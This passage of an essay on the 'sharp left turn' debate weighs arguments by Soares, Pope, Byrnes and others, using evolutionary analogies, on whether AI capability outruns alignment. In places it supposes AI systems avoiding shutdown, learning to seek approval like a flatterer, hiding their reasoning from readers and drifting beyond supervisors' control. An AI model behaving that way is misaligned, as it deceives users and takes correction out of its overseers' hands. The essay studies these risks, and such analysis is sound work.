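Ngo's main question is about Soares's further claim that growing ability will break whatever alignment a system already has. He grants that there is a logical structure to accurate thinking, of the kind that solves scientific problems, and another to pursuing goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. But he asks why a system wouldn't come close to mastering the first well before it masters the second. He takes Yudkowsky's answer to be that they are basically the same structure, and asks which intuitions or theorems support that.

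He offers a parallel from physics. Someone living before the industrial revolution might have argued that matter and energy are the same thing at bottom, that people would soon command enormous amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the relation between the two quantities is

$$E = mc^2$$

and $c^2$ is about $9 \times 10^{16}$ in standard units. Creating a single gram of matter would take at least $9 \times 10^{13}$ joules, which is the full output of a one-gigawatt power station for 25 hours. Two things can be one at a deep level and still arrive centuries apart.

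The third conclusion, that people will not be able to correct the failure, depends heavily on this. If superhuman science came first, developers could use it for alignment research while their systems still accepted correction. Some critics go further and expect very useful systems with hardly any goals, such as an AI that designs chips but has no model of the world outside them.

The logarithm example is a partial counterargument. The model found its mistake because it was trying to get a simulation to work, so at least some correction of skill depends on having aims and sticking to them. But a model that only predicts the next word of a text gets an error signal with every word, whatever its aims and even if it has none.

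The human example seems to support Ngo here. Humans reached the Moon with aims that were often confused and inconsistent, and Soares himself says that they are not very "lawful" thinkers. But the objection doesn't remove the free parameter, because a creature that pursues sweets in a muddled, half-hearted way can still be pursuing sweets rather than the fitness that selection favoured. Ngo's question instead casts doubt on the prediction that greater ability will actively destroy the alignment developers have achieved.

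### Judging outcomes and producing them

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He found the claim plausible until he thought about it in depth, and then concluded that judging outcomes is probably easier to learn than bringing them about. If so, a system's sense of what people want should extend well beyond what the system can do.

Byrnes illustrates the idea with a super-plague, which he firmly opposes creating even though he doesn't know how to make one. People have preferences about many things that nobody yet knows how to achieve. An AI that had absorbed those preferences could apply them to its own new powers and ask when it was unsure.

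The rise of language models has strengthened the case against this asymmetry. In 2019 the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself, and it was hard to see how anyone would teach them human values. Models now begin by learning from large amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former alignment researcher, told the news site Transformer that the result "understands human values fairly innately". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise thinks models take on humanlike motivations from this training. If models already understand human values, alignment may only require getting them to act on that understanding. Critics of the asymmetry note that GPT-3, an earlier language model, cost millions of dollars to train, while the extra training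 that taught it to summarize well cost thousands.

Judging an outcome sometimes takes much of the skill that producing it would take, though. Almost anyone can reject a plague when it is described as one, but the same person could not tell from a DNA sequence whether it would cause a plague.

Understanding a goal is also different from having it, and here the persistence premise counts directly against Millidge's argument. Modern people can define inclusive genetic fitness and judge quite well which choices would raise it, but they do not care about it. However, they learned the concept after their drives had evolved. Selection could not attach those drives to an idea of fitness because no brain contained one yet. Developers who train a language model on preferences are working with a system that already has some idea of what people want, and human evolution includes no test of that method.

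The pointer could still attach to the wrong thing. What people want is similar to what they will approve of, so a model trained on ratings may learn to care about approval instead, like the flatterer in the earlier example. Byrnes describes the disagreement in similar terms. Both sides can agree that an AI with a robust wish to be helpful would apply it very widely, but they disagree about whether training produces that wish or one that holds only while the AI's ideas and options stay close to what its trainers knew.

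## The case that fast learning inside slow selection explains both

Quintin Pope explains the human case without the asymmetry premise. In his view, people reached the Moon and invented the condom because their ancestors' brains learned much faster than selection acted. Each brain lasted only a few decades, and selection, which acted about once a generation, could neither preserve nor correct what the brain had learned. Pope offered this explanation in April 2023 to argue that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI.

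### What each generation used to lose

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species. Over their lives, the members of one generation learn where the water is, which plants make them ill and which nearby animals bite, and their brains make many billions of small adjustments as they learn. When the animals die, those adjustments are lost. The next generation inherits only a slight change in how common each gene variant is, so it has to learn nearly everything again.

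Humans die too, but they first pass on some of what they learned. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the outputs of another. Children get better material to learn from than their parents had. *The cultural evolution of technology* supports this part of the account. It reports that even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools that populations built up over many generations and that one person typically could not invent.

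A simple model shows why this could produce a leap. Suppose selection adds an amount $g$ of useful information to the genes in each generation, and a person learns an amount $L$ in a lifetime. The next generation keeps a share $f$ of that learning and builds on it. After $n$ generations, an adult has

$$K_n = L + n(g + fL)$$

Without culture, $f$ is zero. A better brain then raises $L$, which helps every generation by the same amount but doesn't make the total grow any faster. Once $f$ rises above zero, $L$ also adds to growth, and if $L$ is very large, even a tiny $f$ makes growth much faster.

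Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but that these improvements made little difference until culture could accumulate, so the leap that followed didn't require brains to suddenly become more general. He explains the breadth of human ability the same way. People kept adding to what there was to learn in more and more fields, a process we sometimes call science.

This explanation competes with Soares's view that all kinds of learners are drawn toward general competence. Pope thinks any process that wasted so much learning would leap ahead once its learners could build on their predecessors' work, so he sees no need for a general tendency to explain the leap. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of the history because many other animals also pass on learned behaviour.

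### How much faster culture runs

To show how large the waste was, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. An update here is one round of adjustment to the brain's connections. The number of updates per person in a generation is

$$N = 2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365.25 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

Pope then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters humanity's lasting knowledge. That leaves about 126,000 updates' worth of learning per generation, against one step of selection, and he rounds the advantage to 100,000. One ten-thousandth of 20 years is about seventeen and a half hours, so each person would contribute less than a day's learning to that knowledge.

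Culture would lose its advantage only if the share fell to one part in 1.26 billion, which is a single update, or half a second of learning in a lifetime.

But this calculation counts one brain update as equal to one whole generation of selection. Pope considers that generous to selection, because the brain probably uses a stronger method of learning, so each of its updates is "probably better" at accumulating information. He doesn't measure either one. If $q$ is the worth of one brain update, measured in generations of selection, the advantage of culture becomes

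$$R = N f q$$

and Pope's figure is the case where $q = 1$. Other values give very different answers.

| Share of learning passed on | $q = 1$ | $q$ = 1 in 1,000 | $q$ = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million | 12,600 | 12.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 | 1.3 | 0.001 |

When the ratio is below 1, genetic evolution is faster than cultural evolution. With Pope's share of one in 10,000, the ratio falls below 1 if a generation of selection is equivalent to more than about 126,000 brain updates.

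$q$ might be small, for two reasons. An update reflects half a second of one person's experience, while a generation of selection reflects the births and deaths of an entire population. And if $q$ were 1, a 20-year-old would have learned as much as selection could add in 1.26 billion generations, which at 20 years each is 25 billion years, nearly twice the age of the universe.

That may not be absurd if we count raw information, since a brain has vastly more adjustable parts than a genome. But raw information is a poor guide to ability. Remembering every face in a village could well take more information than a small genetic change that lets adults digest milk, yet being able to digest milk might matter more to survival.

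The share of learning that is passed on is also easy to overestimate, because only new knowledge adds to what humanity knows. A toddler learning to walk makes millions of updates but adds nothing new. But Pope counts the updates in only one brain. A thousand people make a thousand times as many, though they mostly learn the same things.

Archaeological evidence also suggests that culture changes faster than bodies do, but by much less. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as arrowheads, clay pipes and longhouses, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. Both rates look faster over short periods, so he used a statistical model to compare them over periods of equal length. Over one year, artefacts typically changed in size by 2.2% and bodies by about 1.5%. Over 1,000 years, the changes were 42% and 6%, which makes the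 cultural rate nearly six times the biological one.

These figures don't refute Pope's, because they measure lengths and thicknesses, which can stay the same while knowledge grows. The comparison also depends on which animals researchers choose, since short-lived species can change quickly. When Perreault counted change per generation instead of per year, culture changed faster over every period.

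He has criticized another comparison by the biologist Armand Leroi's team because its animals had generations of about a year. Leroi told Inside Science that he expects computers would have shown very fast change, but his team couldn't get data on them.

More recently, Perreault estimated how long humans would have taken to spread across the Earth without culture. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* (2026) describes how he used range maps of nearly 6,000 mammal species to work out how much evolutionary change usually goes with occupying a given area. Humans spread across the Earth in about 300,000 years, whereas a typical mammal lineage would have needed 88 million years and would have split into some 2,200 species. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, agrees that culture was probably a key factor but adds that cooperation,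 language or individual intellect might also explain the speed.

The speed premise requires only that learning and culture outran the genes, so a factor of six or 300 would be enough. Pope's conclusion about AI depends more on the size of the gap. He describes the human leap, in the comments under his post, as a sudden gain of between five and nine orders of magnitude in usable learning, and considers a similar jump in AI unlikely. Nine orders of magnitude corresponds to the billion updates in a lifetime, and five to what remains after the losses he assumes. If $q$ is really one in 1,000, the gain from culture was closer to two orders of magnitude, and a comparable jump in AI would be easier to imagine.

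### Why the brain's rewards leave out fitness

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope had already argued that selection shaped human values only indirectly, by working on how brains learn and on their reward circuitry, the parts of the brain that respond to things like food and make people more likely to repeat whatever led to them. If we knew exactly how a person learns, what they find rewarding and what has happened to them, we could learn nothing more about their values from the fact that selection favours fitness.

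Rewarding fitness itself would have been very difficult, because it shows up in descendants, often long after the behaviour that produced them and sometimes after the parent's death. A learner rewarded so rarely and so late could hardly work out what it had done right. Engineers have the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. A standard solution, called reward shaping, is to reward useful steps along the way. Pope thinks selection did something similar, for example by rewarding sex, which comes well before grandchildren. He doubts that anything in the human reward system rewards fitness directly.

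Selection also could not make people value fitness directly, because no ancestral human had the concept, so nobody could value it slightly more than their neighbours did. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only change the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

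The same post describes how people come to like ice cream. When a child eats ice cream, the reward circuits for sugar, fat and salt respond, and the child becomes more likely to seek it out again. Companies can make money from foods that trigger these circuits strongly, so they develop more of them.

Every part of the child's brain has worked as usual, and a child who never tastes ice cream doesn't acquire a taste for it. Pope's lesson for developers is simply to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use reward functions learned by an AI and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

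### Different training runs

People who treat evolution as a warning often say that selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and that we now see how they behave outside it. Pope thinks this confuses two levels of a learner. Training an AI changes its weights, which store what it has learned. The equivalent in a person is the pattern of connections in the brain. Experience shapes most of these connections, though selection specifies a few, such as the circuits that control the heartbeat. Selection changes the genes, which set up how the brain learns, much as training code does for a neural network.

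A forager 30,000 years ago and an accountant today are therefore the products of two different training runs. Similar genes set up both brains, but each learned separately from its own surroundings. Pope expects two systems that learned from different data to differ more than a single system changes when it moves to a new environment. If so, treating human history as one long training run would make AI systems look less predictable than they are.

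The coin-collecting agent, by contrast, was a single trained system that met new conditions after its training. The nearest human equivalent would be an adult forager who walks into a supermarket with her tastes already formed. Her choices on the first day would show how her old values worked in new conditions, but her brain would soon start learning from the food there.

One could object that the reward circuitry did carry over from the old conditions to the new ones. Selection tuned it in one environment, and it now guides learning in another. Pope accepts this much. In a reply under his post, he imagines an automatic search for a reward function $F$, chosen because AIs that train on $F$ score well on some other test $C$. If $F$ only rewards things that happen to correlate with $C$, developers should expect trouble when they train new AIs on the same $F$ in a different environment. The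 AIs will learn to get what $F$ rewards, and this may no longer help them with $C$.

This is the human case if $C$ is fitness and $F$ is the brain's rewards. The reward circuitry failed to generalize, even though each brain learned normally from it. Pope's distinction matters because AI developers can rewrite a reward function before the next training run, or add human approval to it, while no one could revise our ancestors' rewards.

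### One arrangement, two effects

In Pope's account, capability escape and value divergence both happened because selection had no access to what a brain learned during its life. But they came about in different ways.

| | Capability escape | Value divergence |
|---|---|---|
| What selection could not do | Keep what brains learned | Correct what brains learned to want |
| Immediate cause | Culture began to carry learning across generations | Brains learned from rewards that had stopped going along with fitness |
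| What would have prevented it | Knowledge that still died with its owner | Surroundings in which the rewards still led to descendants |

Either effect can still occur without the other, as with the toddler's lemonade and the early farmers. So a common origin doesn't mean the two effects arrive together, as Soares predicts they will in AI.

This explanation barely needs the asymmetry premise that reality corrects beliefs better than values in every kind of learner, because selection could correct neither during a lifetime. It also gives us reason to expect the persistence premise to hold. People usually learn about genetics, if they ever do, after years of learning what they enjoy, and understanding how inheritance works doesn't make having a tenth child more rewarding.

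The explanation is weaker if we take it to mean that values go wrong only in a system with two levels. A commenter under Pope's post argues that humans would have had similar problems if selection had acted on behaviour directly. In a complicated environment, many motives fit everything a learner has experienced, and most of them will do badly somewhere else.

Pope strongly disagrees. Selection that acted directly on behaviour would be a kind of random search, which he says approximates gradient descent. He expects the results of such selection to depend mostly on how a learner's settings translate into behaviour, and genes translate into behaviour very differently from network weights.

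The coin experiment supports the commenter on one point. The agent had no inner learner with its own reward system, yet it still pursued the wrong goal when the coin moved. So the two-level arrangement can explain why human motives diverged from fitness, but single-level training can fail in a similar way.

### What AI developers would have to copy

Pope thinks a sharp left turn could happen in AI for the same reasons as in humans only if a developer did three things.

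1. Deliberately create a learner inside the training process, with a training objective of its own that makes no mention of human values.
2. Give this inner learner billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has.
3. Let it run freely, without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

The brain is the inner learner in humans, and it is trained on some mixture of predicting sensory input and getting reward. Selection never intervenes while a teenager is learning something that won't improve fitness. Pope suggests that anyone worried they have built such a system by accident should look for a part that updates its settings about a billion times more often than the main training process does.

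He considers this arrangement bad engineering, even for a developer who cares only about capability. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the two-loop method described earlier, used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop as in its outer one, far less than a billion times. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop's work and got about the same performance. Developers mostly prefer to spend their computing power on one large training run. OpenAI tested its methods for GPT-4 (2023) on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

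AI does seem to resemble animals in one way, since developers often train a new model from scratch and so discard the computation that went into the old one. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that there isn't much to save. If each takes ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} + \dots = \frac{1}{9}$$

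of what the newest one needs. Even perfect recycling would add only about 11%, compared with a 126,000-fold gain for humans on Pope's assumptions. If each model used only twice as much, recycling would double the total, which is still a modest gain beside the human one.

Byrnes thinks the world as a whole could meet the three conditions, even if no single developer would. He argues that some groups will ignore safety, and that one group's training run may produce important abilities no earlier system had. Pope replied that no developer would suddenly get 100,000 times more computing power than every predecessor. Byrnes answered that a better algorithm, or a way for models to keep learning by themselves, could be enough. Pope agrees that such jumps are more likely, but he says they would not repeat the human mechanism and treats them as separate routes to fast progress.

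Another commenter asked whether reasoning models already come close to meeting the conditions. These models work through hard problems in long written chains of thought, and developers reward them for reaching the right answer. According to a reply under Pope's post, their training differs from human evolution in two ways. Training can adjust a model according to what its reasoning contains, while selection can't use an animal's experiences. The model also starts each problem with learned knowledge of human values, which a newborn brain lacks.

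According to the same reply, the first difference will probably shrink, because developers may find that models reason better in a form other than human language. People would then have trouble reading and correcting the reasoning.

### Whether the explanation is any comfort

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't see why an inner learner would have to be deliberate, or billions of times stronger than the outer process. He thinks it might only need to be strong enough that the outer process couldn't control it. Pope answers that his list is about repeating what happened to humans, and that AI could become misaligned in other ways.

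Mowshowitz has a different objection to the claim about training runs. If modern people are fresh systems that learned from new data, then what a system ends up valuing depends entirely on the learner, its data and the conditions of its training. AI developers will keep changing all of these as they repeatedly train more capable systems, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone should feel better about the likely results.

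Pope finds the objection baffling. Programmers choose the data and the training process, which produce the system's values, and he can't see where else the values would come from. Once the data and the process are fixed, the programmers' intentions make no further difference. He also suspects a misunderstanding. By the inner learner he meant the brain's basic way of adjusting its connections, not the mind that eventually results. In an AI, this corresponds to the entire training process.

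Mowshowitz admits he had partly confused the two but still isn't reassured. He expects both the power of the learning process and what it learns from to change rapidly, and Pope himself says that different data can produce very different values.

Pope is right that dependence on data is not a problem in itself. Developers can choose what a model is trained on and intervene when it learns the wrong thing, whereas natural selection had no such control over what a child saw or learned. But this control helps only if developers can tell in advance which values a given set of data will produce, and the contrast with evolution doesn't show that they can.

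Pope turns to the way individual people acquire their values, which he considers much closer to AI training. In his experience, someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and he doesn't expect that person to wipe out dogs if given great power. People also don't simply chase reward. Most would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed a member of their family, because they have come to care about that person. Pope counts this as a kind of misalignment, since the brain's learning process works to increase reward. He also concedes that the stability of people's values has limits, and that many people who could alter their own minds would do it recklessly and harm themselves.

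## The case that new knowledge changes the conditions values were built for

Pope attributes the human leap to knowledge beginning to outlive the people who acquired it. Steven Byrnes, who researches neuroscience and AI safety, thinks this is only part of how people came to know so much. He also connects human ability to human values differently, arguing in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025) that growing knowledge gave people options that didn't exist when their drives took shape, and that their behaviour moved away from fitness as a result.

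### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes points out that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without outside examples, but it had a built-in simulator that could recognize checkmate. Mathematicians developed their whole subject without any such built-in check.

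Byrnes divides this open-ended learning into three parts. People generate ideas, select the better ones, and build new ideas on those that survive. Natural selection works the same way, with genetic variations in place of ideas.

People can select ideas using outside evidence, such as a bridge falling down, and what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Natural selection works only through outside evidence, so it needs an enormous amount of trial and error. The mathematicians in the building rely on discernment alone. Most research uses both evidence and discernment. Even where evidence is plentiful, researchers need discernment to decide which experiment to run and what the result means, and their discernment can improve with practice without anyone checking their answers.

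Byrnes counts passing on ideas as part of generating them, and complains that Pope explains only the passing on. A population that passed on ideas without selecting among them would transmit its mistakes as accurately as its discoveries.

The complaint is a little unfair, because Pope does discuss accumulation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where he describes a bottleneck in "cross-generational accumulation". Byrnes also quotes a passage in which Pope says self-teaching depends on a learner's ability to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. But that ability plays little part in Pope's explanation of the human leap.

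Animal research gives some support to Byrnes's emphasis on learning with no fixed limit. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that accumulation and faithful copying are unlikely to explain human success, since other species have both.

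### Ev returns after 100,000 years

In Byrnes's story, the demigod Ev designs the human body and brain 100,000 years ago. She wants each person to come close to maximizing their own genetic fitness, given how everyone else behaves. She is clever but doesn't know everything.

Ev gives people a powerful ability to learn, and then has to decide what they will find rewarding. To keep them from getting injured, she adds sensors for damage and makes pain unpleasant. She makes sweetness pleasant, especially when they are hungry, so that they will eat sugary food. She makes novelty and beauty enjoyable so that they will explore. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they behave well, and leaves.

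Ev comes back in 2025. People now satisfy their love of exploring in video-game landscapes, without leaving the house. They take hormones to prevent pregnancy and drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Ev had some warning, because contraception and mind-altering drugs already existed in her test groups, but Byrnes thinks she would be surprised at how things turned out.

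Genetic evolution plays no part in this argument, because Byrnes asks readers to assume that 5,000 generations are too few for it to matter. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains and no new lessons from outside. Abilities can therefore grow beyond a designer's control, and behaviour can surprise the designer, even when learning is not outpacing a slow process of selection. Pope's account, by contrast, depends on that slow process.

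The two accounts also differ about what happens next. Pope describes a single bottleneck that culture removed, while Byrnes expects Ev to be even more shocked if she returns after another 100,000 years away, because people are still generating, selecting and building on ideas.

Byrnes prefers this story to evolution as a model for AI because he expects developers to write an AI's rewards themselves. His later post *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) counts two steps from natural selection to behaviour: selection shapes people's drives, and those drives shape what people do. Ev is only one step from behaviour. Byrnes thinks one step is probably better than two, but he also thinks nobody yet knows what rewards to write.

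### From new options to a wider gap

In the story, greater ability produces new options, which change the conditions people live in, and the new conditions expose a gap between a proxy and its purpose.

A simple model shows how the gap can open while the drives stay the same. Let $A$ be the set of options open to a person, and let $r(a)$ be how well option $a$ satisfies the person's drives. Suppose the person always picks the most satisfying option:

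$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} r(a)$$

Ev chose $r$ so that, among the options in ancient Africa, the most satisfying one was usually also good for fitness. New knowledge then enlarges $A$ to a bigger set $A'$. If all the old options are still available,

$$\max_{a \in A'} r(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} r(a)$$

People's drives are therefore satisfied at least as well as before, but nothing follows about their fitness. The scores below are invented.

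| Option | Satisfies the drives | Effect on fitness | Available to foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Figs | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Honey | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Soft drinks | 9 | −1 | No |

A forager picks honey, which adds 6 to fitness. Once soft drinks are on sale, a person with the same drives picks them instead, which lowers fitness by 1.

Inventors, like ice cream companies, tend to look for new options that score high on $r$. Byrnes sees the same pattern in social media, television and fentanyl, which all act on people's drives more directly than what came before. He thinks technology has mostly left social drives intact so far because it offers no strong substitute for other people, but he worries that AI companions could become one.

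Biologists call this kind of gap evolutionary mismatch. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016) defines it as a change in the environment that wholly or partly prevents a trait from producing the effects it was selected for. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles because the bottles exaggerate the colour and gloss of a female. Unlike the beetles, people create many of the novelties that mislead them, and Yong and colleagues think this may leave humans more prone to mismatch than other animals. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* (2019) likewise traces social media and the technology for planning births to evolved human psychology.

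In this account, as in the bottling plant example, capability escape and value divergence still have separate mechanisms. Open-ended learning triggers the divergence by raising ability, but a change of climate could have triggered it too. If Ev had made people want fitness itself, the same learning would have given them better ways to pursue it.

It also matters whether the gap is between a learner's wants and its drives or between its drives and Ev's purpose. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that continuing rewards keep a learner's wants roughly in line with its drives. For example, someone who has never tasted ice cream may misjudge how much they will like it, but one spoonful corrects the mistake. Byrnes allows two exceptions: actions that cannot be undone, and experiences that a learner deliberately avoids, as when someone refuses an addictive drug for fear of getting hooked. But tasting more ice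 cream does not bring the drives back into line with Ev's purpose.

### Inventions that close the gap

Greater ability can also keep conditions the same. Laland and Brown (2006) argue in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* that people mostly change their surroundings to suit themselves. Biologists use the term "niche construction" for the way organisms alter the conditions they live in. Termites build thick-walled mounds that protect their larvae from heat and cold, and people use clothes, fires and air conditioning for the same purpose. A family that moves somewhere colder and wears coats is exposed to less of a temperature change than a family that moves without them.

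Laland and Brown accept that inventions cause new problems, but they expect further inventions to solve most of them. Crowded cities spread measles, smallpox and typhoid, and people responded with drains, water treatment and vaccines. Where inventions don't help, genes may change. When yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, mosquitoes bred in the standing water and malaria spread. Selection then favoured the sickle-cell gene variant, which protects people who carry one copy.

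Ev's story leaves out this genetic repair. Laland and Brown cite a review in which selection of typical strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. Ev was away 200 times as long. Selection would have to continue in the same direction to have its full effect, but Byrnes's assumption that genes don't change is clearly too simple as history. This is less of a problem for his argument, because he needs to show only that ability and behaviour could have escaped Ev without genetic change.

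Laland and Brown concede that the taste for sugar, salt and fat is an exception. They suggested in 2006 that people might eventually deal with it through diet pills or other medicines. Byrnes lists one such drug, Ozempic, among Ev's surprises. It overrides a drive that she installed, but it may also bring people's eating closer to what she wanted.

Contraception is harder to fit into the niche-construction account. Typhoid makes people miserable as well as killing them, so they have reason to get rid of it, and doing so also helps their genes. Someone who uses contraception to avoid having children has solved the problem that mattered to them, and any loss to their genes gives them no reason to invent a remedy. Niche construction should therefore keep behaviour adaptive where drives and fitness still agree, but it may widen the gap where they don't.

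### What Ev's absence contributes

Byrnes's view needs the reach premise, because people who never got beyond foraging would not have created the new options. It also needs the proxy premise. The asymmetry premise matters less than it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody corrected the drives in this story only because Ev was away, and she might have found them easy to correct.

The absence of anyone to adjust human drives is therefore as important as the drives themselves. If someone had been able to adjust them every ten years, they could have made sugar less rewarding when the first refineries opened. People could also have corrected the problem themselves by adopting fitness as their goal once they understood it, so the argument still implicitly relies on the persistence premise.

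The speed of change matters only relative to how quickly Ev can make corrections. If conditions change by an amount $v$ each year and she visits every $T$ years, they change by $vT$ between visits. She could therefore keep up with fast learners by visiting often, or lose track of slow ones if she stayed away long enough.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) calls this room for change "slack", meaning how far a learner can go before an outer process corrects it. Slack depends on information as well as time, because a designer who visits every day but cannot tell what people have learned is little better than an absent one. A commenter there doubts that measuring slack would settle the argument. Finding a lot of slack would lead Pope's side to concede, but finding little would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also doubt that people can and will make the corrections.

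### Developers who stay

AI developers can test a system before releasing it, inspect its workings, watch what it does and retrain it, rather than leaving it alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes calls this an important objection, especially as it applies to supervising a system while it runs. In the comments, he agrees that problems like the sharp left turn would disappear if AIs always shared their supervisors' concepts and abilities, and the supervisors kept realigning them at every step. He considers that assumption dubious.

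Byrnes expects less from testing in advance, because an AI that runs a company has to keep working out things that nobody knew when it was tested. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, but he still has very little idea what humanity will be like in the future.

*Foom & Doom 2* explains why supervisors might fall behind. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, and a weaker AI that people trust checks one decision in a thousand. Each decision depends on six months of learning that the checker lacks, so Byrnes thinks checking a few decisions would be hardly any easier than redoing the whole project. If the checker acquired all that learning, its motives might shift too.

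This probably overstates the difficulty. Auditors check companies without repeating years of their work, though they miss some frauds. The argument is more convincing for an AI that works alone for months than for one that reports to people every hour. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that the AI models then publicly available did little if any open-ended learning, so he considered much of the evidence from supervising them irrelevant.

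Developers may also be able to give an AI better goals than Ev could give people. One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that human drives carry over badly to new conditions because genes could only specify responses to simple signals from the senses, and that goals built from concepts, such as human flourishing, should carry over better. Byrnes takes the idea seriously but remains mostly pessimistic, because the concepts would have to survive many rounds of new ideas, including the AI's ideas about itself.

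### Whether Ev should have seen it coming

Many of Ev's surprises look predictable. A designer who makes sweetness rewarding and gives people the ability to invent things might well guess that they will invent sweeter things. Byrnes hopes AI developers will do better than Ev, but he expects some to be careless. He also warns that her mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. An AI might think of options that its developers never considered.

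Ev could have predicted some things without knowing the details. A commenter notes that people still avoid pain and injury, even though the dangers now include cars. Developers might also be able to rely on an AI's strongest and most thoroughly trained aversions, such as an aversion to killing people. Another commenter points out that societies sometimes notice when a product exploits their drives. People have turned against nicotine, for example, and Ev might have foreseen both cigarettes and the campaign against them.

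### When a surprise is not a failure

Ev is fictional, so Byrnes can give her any further aims he likes. He imagines that people replace their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute called XNA. Ev might be pleased if she wanted fitness in terms of any molecule that carries genes, but it would be a catastrophe if she wanted it in terms of DNA in particular. She would have designed the same people in either case, so nothing about them reveals which she wanted. Byrnes dismisses such questions as "very stupid", since for him the point is that she is surprised.

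His conclusion is therefore weaker than the claim that human values went wrong. A reader suggests that even video games may be working as Ev intended, since many popular ones exercise useful mental skills, and people who explore a landscape on a screen may be more likely to go hiking afterwards. Ev does have one definite aim in the story, that people should spread their own genes, and she could judge contraception against that. But a long list of surprises cannot show how far people have fallen short of that aim.

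Developers, unlike Ev, have real aims that a surprise could violate. Byrnes mentions that developers could accept surprises by giving AIs social and moral drives that the developers approve of, then trusting whatever the AIs come to want after learning and reflection. People already do something similar when they leave the future to their children without knowing what the children will do with it.

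## What made human capability rise so quickly

Soares, Pope and Byrnes all accept that people came to do things their ancestors were never selected to do. They disagree about what made this possible, and so do the archaeologists and psychologists who study human origins. Individual brains may have improved until they could handle almost any problem. People may have begun to copy each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up. Populations may have grown large and connected enough to produce many ideas and keep them. Or culture may have become a second evolutionary process, which accelerated once ideas spread to new people faster than they were forgotten.

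More than one of these explanations could be true, but they support the argument to different degrees. If better brains made the difference, the reach premise is true of a single person, and a single AI might have similar reach. On the other three, the premise is true mainly of populations. The speed premise fits those three more easily. Brains improve through genetic selection, so a rise that came from brains alone could hardly have been faster than selection, unless a small genetic change produced a very large gain in ability.

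### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply had better brains for everything, children should beat apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

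On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick and adding quantities. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33 to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans start with special skills for learning from other people, and that most of their other mental advantages develop from what they learn this way.

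The comparison has some weaknesses. A human ran all the tests, so in the social tasks the children were interpreting a member of their own species and the apes were not. The children had also been using language for about a year. They were two and a half, and a general advantage in reasoning might appear only later. The researchers chose that age because older children would have had schooling, which would make it hard to tell whether they did better because of their brains or their education.

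A commenter with a background in neuroscience defends the role of brains under Jan Kulveit's reply to Pope, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. The commenter suggests that human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, and that selection then improved their organization for some 250,000 years, a change that fossils would barely show. As partial support, the commenter cites a human gene that gives brain cells more connections and made mice better at solving puzzles. If this is right, better brains helped cause the rise in capability, but the speed premise is false for most of that period because selection was producing the rise.

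It may be impossible to separate brains from culture. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that each shaped the other for millions of years. For example, a hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that steadies the middle of the hand against heavy loads. Key calls it a "chicken and egg" problem whether people needed this projection to make much use of large hand-axes, or hand-axes gave an advantage to those who had it. In either case, genes and tools had time to adjust to each other.

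### Copying without much progress

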